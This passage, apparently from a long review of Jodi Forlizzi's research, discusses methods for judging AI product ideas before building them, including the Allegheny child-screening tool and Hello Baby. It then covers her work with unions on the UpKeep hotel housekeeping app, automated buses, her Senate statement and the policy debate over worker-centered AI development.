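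They ended with seven three-by-three grids. Three cover the main judgments: whether the system will perform well enough to be worth having, whether it will work worse for some groups of people, and how serious its errors will be. The other four help a team make those judgments by covering the quality of the data, important facts missing from it, how many errors users expect, and how easily anyone can notice and correct a mistake. A team places its idea on each grid and sees whether it lands in a danger zone.

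The clearest example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, the tool uses public records to estimate how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. Staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. Above a certain score, they must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the requirement.

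This idea fails on the grids before anyone writes code. The tool would have to be excellent, because a false alarm can help break up a family and a missed case can end in a child's death. But the records are patchy and often out of date, and they contain more about poor and minority families, who use public services more. A 2014 change in state law had widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, so older and newer records were inconsistent. Hotline workers also need to decide whether a child is safe now, but the tool's score covers the next two years.

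The county later used similar records for a program called Hello Baby. Its model estimates which newborns are likely to enter foster care by age three, and the county offers their families extra help, which they can refuse. A family flagged by mistake receives an unnecessary offer, while one the model misses can still use the services open to everybody. A moderately accurate model is therefore good enough, and Saxena and colleagues place Hello Baby in the safer areas of the grids.

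The comparison shows well that the same data can suit one task and not another. But Hello Baby looks safer here partly because the grids leave out unintended privacy violations, as the researchers acknowledge. In Lee's taxonomy, combining records to predict something about a person is itself a privacy risk, called "aggregation". A team would need both the grids and the taxonomy to see this risk. Parents might well object to a county agency estimating whether they will lose their baby, even if the letter that follows is kind.

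The researchers also tested the method on six existing systems, and they knew how each had turned out before placing it on the grids. It is much easier to find the flaw in an idea that has already failed. Estimates of what AI can do also go out of date. In another example, about a bot that wrote error-filled articles for the website Gizmodo, the researchers treat putting the *Star Wars* films in order as something language models cannot do, but current models do it easily. The case against the screening tool holds up better, because a more capable model would still have to rely on the same patchy records.

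### Choosing among ideas

Jung and colleagues then worked with professionals. They wanted a team to be able to compare 10 to 20 ideas and choose among them within two hours. The team would weigh the benefits of each idea against four risks: that it would not work, would cost too much, would find no users or would do harm. They deliberately treated ethics as one business risk among several, because earlier research had found that companies resisted separate ethics procedures, which they saw as a poor fit with the way they worked.

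The researchers used research through design. They first collected existing ways of choosing ideas, such as having people vote with sticky dots, then made their own materials and watched professionals use them. The professionals were open to discussing ethical problems at this stage and could agree on ideas with low risk and high benefit. Nobody built the chosen ideas, so the study cannot show that they would have turned out better than the rejected ones.

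The participants also said that they did not often brainstorm new products or services, which left the researchers wondering who did. If executives or clients choose the idea before the team meets, a better method of choosing will not help the team much. The researchers mention the common estimate that about 85 percent of AI projects fail, and they suspect that poor ideas are a large part of the reason. That estimate is weakly sourced, since *AI Mismatches* takes it from a 2021 column on the *Forbes* website.

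Forlizzi has continued to work on both AI governance and the design of particular products. In 2025 she co-wrote a systematic review of tools for responsible AI governance, covering who each tool is for and which stage of a project it serves. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on how designers use AI in their own work, cites *AI Mismatches*. Since 2021 she has helped lead AI-CARING, a research institute funded by the National Science Foundation that develops AI to assist groups of people such as an older person's relatives and carers. This work returns to the problem behind the product ecology, but with software that can act on someone's behalf. She and her colleagues stated the difficulty in the title of a 2024 paper, "Who Should the AI Agent Work for in the Older Adult's Care Network?"

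## Research with unions on AI and work, 2020–2026

The question of whom an AI system should serve also comes up in paid jobs, where employers usually choose the software that staff have to use. Around 2020, Forlizzi began working with labor unions, which can sometimes win staff a say through a contract.

Forlizzi planned a one-day workshop for CHI 2020 with seven other researchers, including Sarah Fox and Chinmay Kulkarni, both then at Carnegie Mellon. Another was Vera Khovanskaya, a doctoral student at Cornell who had studied how industrial unions resisted some of management's methods and borrowed others. The workshop proposal, *Worker-Centered Design* (Fox, Khovanskaya and colleagues, 2020), described early projects in which technologists and trade unions had worked together to protect skilled jobs. The organizers wanted HCI researchers to ask what makes a job good, join campaigns that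 workers had already started, and try to change policy. Forlizzi, Fox and Khovanskaya published another paper together in October 2025.

Forlizzi's main partners have been the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 American unions, and its Technology Institute, along with UNITE HERE, the member union that represents hotel workers. She and UNITE HERE obtained National Science Foundation (NSF) funding to study algorithmic management, in which software assigns, orders or monitors work that a human supervisor used to direct. Uber was among the first firms to try it, according to *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025). Much of the research on algorithmic management has been about drivers and other gig workers, who mostly work alone, whereas hotel housekeepers rely on one another and still have human supervisors.

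### How the software orders the rooms

In *Designing for Wellbeing*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) studied an app that many hotels use to run housekeeping. The team included Forlizzi, Kulkarni, specialists in hotels and labor relations, and Ben Begleiter of UNITE HERE. They called the app "UpKeep" to hide the identities of the vendor and participants.

Before UpKeep, a housekeeper received a paper list each morning and cleaned the rooms in whatever order she liked. She might change the linen in all of them and then go back for the bathrooms. With UpKeep, she carried a phone or tablet, and at most of the participants' hotels the app set the order. At some hotels, it showed her only one room at a time. A supervisor could add "rush" rooms during the day, often without saying why.

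Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in a later study, *Working Together*, that the software is meant to get particular rooms ready quickly. It may put a VIP's room first even if the housekeeper is at the other end of the building.

This order doesn't account for how far she has to walk or how hard each room is to clean. She may have to push a loaded cart across several floors. The 2023 study gives the cart's weight as 400 pounds, though Forlizzi has since used figures between 200 and 300. The app may also assign her several "checkout" rooms in a row, which need a full cleaning for the next guest. A "stayover" room is lighter work and gives her a chance to recover. One housekeeper said that eight checkouts in a row were overwhelming, and that she and her coworkers had asked for a stayover after every two. Many hotels had also cut back on daily cleaning, which left fewer stayovers to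 clean and made the checkout rooms dirtier. Another woman described bathtubs that had turned black after four days.

Some work never appears in the app, such as bringing towels to a guest who stops a housekeeper in the hallway. Other tasks appear late. One woman said she got in trouble because the front desk sometimes entered a request an hour after it came in, so it looked as if she had ignored it.

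The app also helped the housekeepers in some ways. They could message a supervisor instead of crossing the building, and record that a room was trashed or still occupied. They also used it to count "credits", the points that set how much work a housekeeper must do in a day. At the hotel in the 2025 study, the union contract gave extra credit for checkout rooms and for moving between floors, which covered some of the effort that the app didn't account for when it ordered the rooms.

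### What the housekeepers proposed

The 2023 study drew on 75 unionized housekeepers, all women, between 2020 and 2022. Sixty-nine took part in three 90-minute workshops, and the team interviewed some participants later. Five who knew the app especially well then each had two one-hour design sessions with the researchers. In the first, each woman described her workarounds and the features she wanted. The researchers then made mock-up screens from the five women's ideas, and in the second session each woman looked at them and considered how each feature would affect her coworkers and managers.

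All five wanted to put their own rooms in order. They also suggested:

- a way to report why they could not finish a room, with automatic requests for any missing supplies
- a status message for when they were busy with work outside the app
- a short note from the supervisor explaining each rush room
- labels showing the type of room, the days since its last cleaning and the travel time to it
- an "assign" button that stops working when a supervisor tries to exceed the limit in the union contract

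At first some of the women also wanted a button for refusing a room. When they saw it on the screen, they realized that using it could put their jobs at risk and that a coworker would still have to clean the room. They kept the idea only for overtime. In an interview alone, they might have listed the refusal button among their top requests.

Several of the other ideas also have drawbacks. A fuller record of a housekeeper's work could help her in a grievance hearing, but a manager could use it to look for idle time.

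The union recruited the participants, and most were active in it and good with the app, so colleagues who struggle with the app or avoid the union might want different things. Because of the pandemic, the researchers worked remotely and could not check how each hotel had set up the software. They concluded that UpKeep already had an option to choose the order of rooms and that most hotels had left it switched off.

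### A hotel where housekeepers choose the order

The later study gives a different explanation. In May 2023 the team spent three days at a unionized West Coast hotel that had used UpKeep for 15 years. They interviewed 60 people, 37 of them housekeepers. The housekeepers could choose the order in which they cleaned rooms, but Spektor and colleagues found that the software had no proper feature for this. The hotel gave every room the same priority, and a housekeeper pressed "come back later" until she reached the room she wanted. She could do this because the union contract gave her the right to ignore the app's order. The team saw this arrangement in use, so their second account is probably better, at least for this hotel.

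The hotel also had a dispatcher hand out extra tasks, which most hotels leave to the software. She recognized all 38 housekeepers on duty by voice and remembered their seniority and remaining credits. This let her adjust the work to each housekeeper, but it was slow, and some felt she was ignoring their requests.

Even in this relatively careful setup, the app interfered with housekeepers' work. Housekeepers with wet or gloved hands had to type in English, which had not been a requirement when some of them were hired. One who did not read English well had memorized which boxes on the screen meant the lamp and the TV. Another was annoyed that a houseman, who carries linen and supplies, had left a microwave in the hallway. She spoke to him in the cafeteria and resented the idea of filing a request in the app, which would alert a supervisor if he did not respond.

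### Bus drivers and automation

Carnegie Mellon researchers also worked with the AFL-CIO's institute and two transit unions on automated buses. From 2021 to 2023, drivers in the United States and Canada told professors of policy and engineering about driving through snow, floods and construction, and finding their way when GPS failed. Drivers also help passengers with disabilities, give directions and deal with medical emergencies. A 2022 white paper from the project concluded that an automated bus could not fill all these roles, even if it could drive itself.

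The drivers know the work best, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs. Their evidence that passengers need a person on board is clearer than their evidence that this person has to drive. A transit agency could accept all their observations and still replace drivers with lower-paid attendants.

### The statement to the Senate

Forlizzi presented the housekeeping research to US senators in a written statement for the AI Insight Forum on innovation on October 24, 2023. It was one of nine private forums that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). Thirteen of the 127 people who attended the first seven forums came from unions.

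In *Statement to the US Senate* (2023), Forlizzi gives four reasons why AI projects fail. Some never perform well enough, like Galactica, a language model for scientific questions, which Meta withdrew after two days. Some cost the provider more than they earn. Amazon, for example, sold its Alexa devices cheaply in the hope that people would shop with them, but apparently never tested whether they would. Others offer nothing to their intended users, which she thinks is true of most AI for healthcare. Still others have ethical problems, such as bias or poor privacy, that often come to light only after release.

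She also writes that nearly 85 percent of companies' AI projects fail before deployment, and that nearly 40 percent of the rest fail afterward. Her note for these figures cites a *New York Times* article about layoffs at Amazon and names Joyce Weiner as its author. Weiner wrote a book about why AI and data science projects fail, so the note probably combines two references by mistake. The 85 percent figure is no better sourced here than in *AI Mismatches*, and neither figure is sourced well enough to rely on.

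Her four recommendations are:

- to involve workers from design through to deployment
- to fund research into how to develop AI that benefits workers, including which lessons apply everywhere and which only to one workplace
- to consider risks before a team has settled on what to build
- to offer more training in digital skills, especially for older workers

For the first, she contrasts "high-road" employers, who compete on quality and invest in their staff, with "low-road" ones, who use technology mainly to cut costs. Her low-road example is stores that cut cashiers when they brought in early self-checkout machines, but then had slower lines and needed skilled staff to oversee the machines. For the second, she cites the hospital robot that one ward liked and another did not.

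The recommendations are sensible, but the list of failures does not support the first one as well as it seems to. UpKeep is not an obvious failure on any of the first three counts, since hotels have paid for it for years and it does what managers want. Software can be a commercial success and still make a job harder, so an employer's self-interest will not always lead it to consult the staff. The better argument for consulting housekeepers is that a bad design makes their jobs harder.

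### The case for worker-centered research

Forlizzi made a fuller case in *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development* (2024), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that she wrote with Amanda Ballantyne, the director of the AFL-CIO's institute, and Crystal Weise. They argue that workers should have a say in publicly funded research on AI and automation because they know the work, live with the results, and their taxes help pay for the research. They put federal research spending at about $200 billion in 2022, including $1.75 billion for AI outside defense. They use "worker-centered research and development" to mean consulting workers, through their unions, from design to deployment.

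Besides the hotel and bus projects, the essay cites a study of industrial robots across 14 industries. Workers with some control over the robots felt more competent and closer to their coworkers than those with less control. This fits the argument, but the workers with more control may have had better jobs to begin with. The essay also describes how telephone operators wrote billing records by hand until companies introduced automatic billing with punch cards. Unions and companies then trained the operators to run the new machines.

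The essay proposes that the government require researchers who receive public money for new technology to work with labor. It also proposes that agencies encourage companies to cooperate with unions, and let grants pay for the staff and systems these partnerships need. Its third proposal is that the government collect better data on which jobs new technology affects, with regular updates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

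The first proposal would have the largest effect and is the hardest to apply. A hotel app has obvious users who share a union, but a new method for training neural networks may have neither. A rule that covered both would produce some partnerships with no real collaboration. The second proposal avoids this problem because it would pay for partnerships that both sides want. It would also benefit projects like Forlizzi's.

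The published responses were friendly. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, wrote one, and Shalin Jyotishi of the think tank New America wrote another, *Worker Voice and Emerging Technology Development* (2025). Jyotishi pointed out that the NSF already asks every applicant how a project will benefit society. He considered involving workers less drastic than it may sound to people in science policy.

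### Bargaining power

The essay offers weaker support for its suggestion that consultation changes the technology people use. It reports that feedback through unions led many hotels to reconsider how much freedom housekeepers should have, but does not say how many. The two hotel studies document changes only in the hotels' settings and rules. At some hotels, housekeepers and managers together removed the screen that showed one room at a time. At others, the union stopped the app from sending people outside their usual block of rooms. Neither study reports that the vendor adopted any of the mock-ups, and in 2023 Spektor and colleagues acknowledged that design sessions do not always bring participants a tangible benefit.

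The housekeepers' most popular idea reached a working hotel through the contract. The refusal button also depends on bargaining power, since it is of little use to someone who would lose her job for pressing it. Consultation without that power can still fix problems that management also wants fixed, such as duplicate requests, but it is unlikely to help when cleaning rooms in the order that suits the housekeeper makes a VIP wait longer.

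In *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), Qin and Cheon argue that HCI has mostly studied how workers coordinate with one another and has neglected the struggle between workers and owners. They draw on Marx's account of how employers get more value from workers than they pay in wages. Their criticism fits the Senate statement, which presents better jobs largely as a way to make innovation succeed. It fits the essay less well, since Forlizzi and her co-authors also call for laws to expand collective bargaining. The AFL-CIO's institute has since helped produce a series of policy briefs with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. One of them, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers adopt AI.

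Relying on unions also has limits. Most American workers do not belong to one, and unions disagree about AI. Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that construction unions are already gaining work from the data center boom, while others concentrate on protecting their members. Arria (2026) writes in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union leaders who have embraced AI face opposition from their members. A researcher who consults union leaders may therefore not learn what the members think.

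### Would it slow useful automation?

Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, spoke at a separate Senate forum on the workforce. In ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*, he rejects the idea that AI should only assist workers and never eliminate jobs. He argues that automation raises productivity, which lowers prices and raises wages, so people spend more and their spending creates new jobs. If Americans had always protected existing jobs, he says, the country would still have elevator and telephone operators.

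Atkinson, who was not answering Forlizzi, agrees with part of her case, that employers can make AI more effective by consulting workers when they introduce it. But he worries that unions will oppose any system that removes jobs. The example of telephone operators shows where the two sides differ. The essay describes operators who kept their jobs when billing changed, while Atkinson has in mind that most of those jobs later disappeared. Both accounts can be true, and good consultation over the billing change did not prevent the later job losses.

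The housekeepers' requests would not stop a hotel from automating its assignments. Some might slow the work a little, as the West Coast hotel's dispatcher did, or delay a particular guest's room. They might also save time, because the housekeepers would walk less. Neither hotel study measured these effects. Atkinson's worry applies much more to the buses, where the workers advised keeping the staff. An agency that required a union's agreement before funding such research could well block a useful system. Requiring only consultation with the union would be less likely to do so, but it would also protect the drivers less.

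### Where the projects stood by late 2026

In September 2024 the NSF signed an agreement with the AFL-CIO and its institute to share information about funding priorities and coordinate programs. In *Labor Meets Science Policy* (2024), Jyotishi called the agreement the first of its kind and said the work would run for five years. It is unclear whether the agreement is still active or has produced anything.

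In mid-2026, Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* (2026) reported that the NSF had so far awarded only an eighth as many new grants that year as in 2025. Proposals to attach conditions to grants have less effect when there are fewer grants. The NSF and the Labor Department also signed an agreement in 2026 to support research, education and workforce development in fields such as AI. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) names only the two agencies as parties. A related NSF program aims to give workers and businesses more access to AI tools and training. This is close to Forlizzi's fourth recommendation to the Senate, but training people to use AI does not give them a say in its design.

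Forlizzi's CV of February 2025 lists "Technology Strategist, AFL-CIO" among her consulting work but gives no dates, so it is unclear whether she still holds the role.

The hotel research continued at least into 2025, when the team published *Working Together*. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in Hotel Housekeeping* lists a $75,000 grant to Forlizzi, Fox and three colleagues for interviews and a national survey of housekeepers' job quality, but gives no project date or results. So far the team has studied only unionized workers, many of them chosen by their union. The survey could show how common the app's problems are and whether housekeepers without a union contract have found ways to avoid them.
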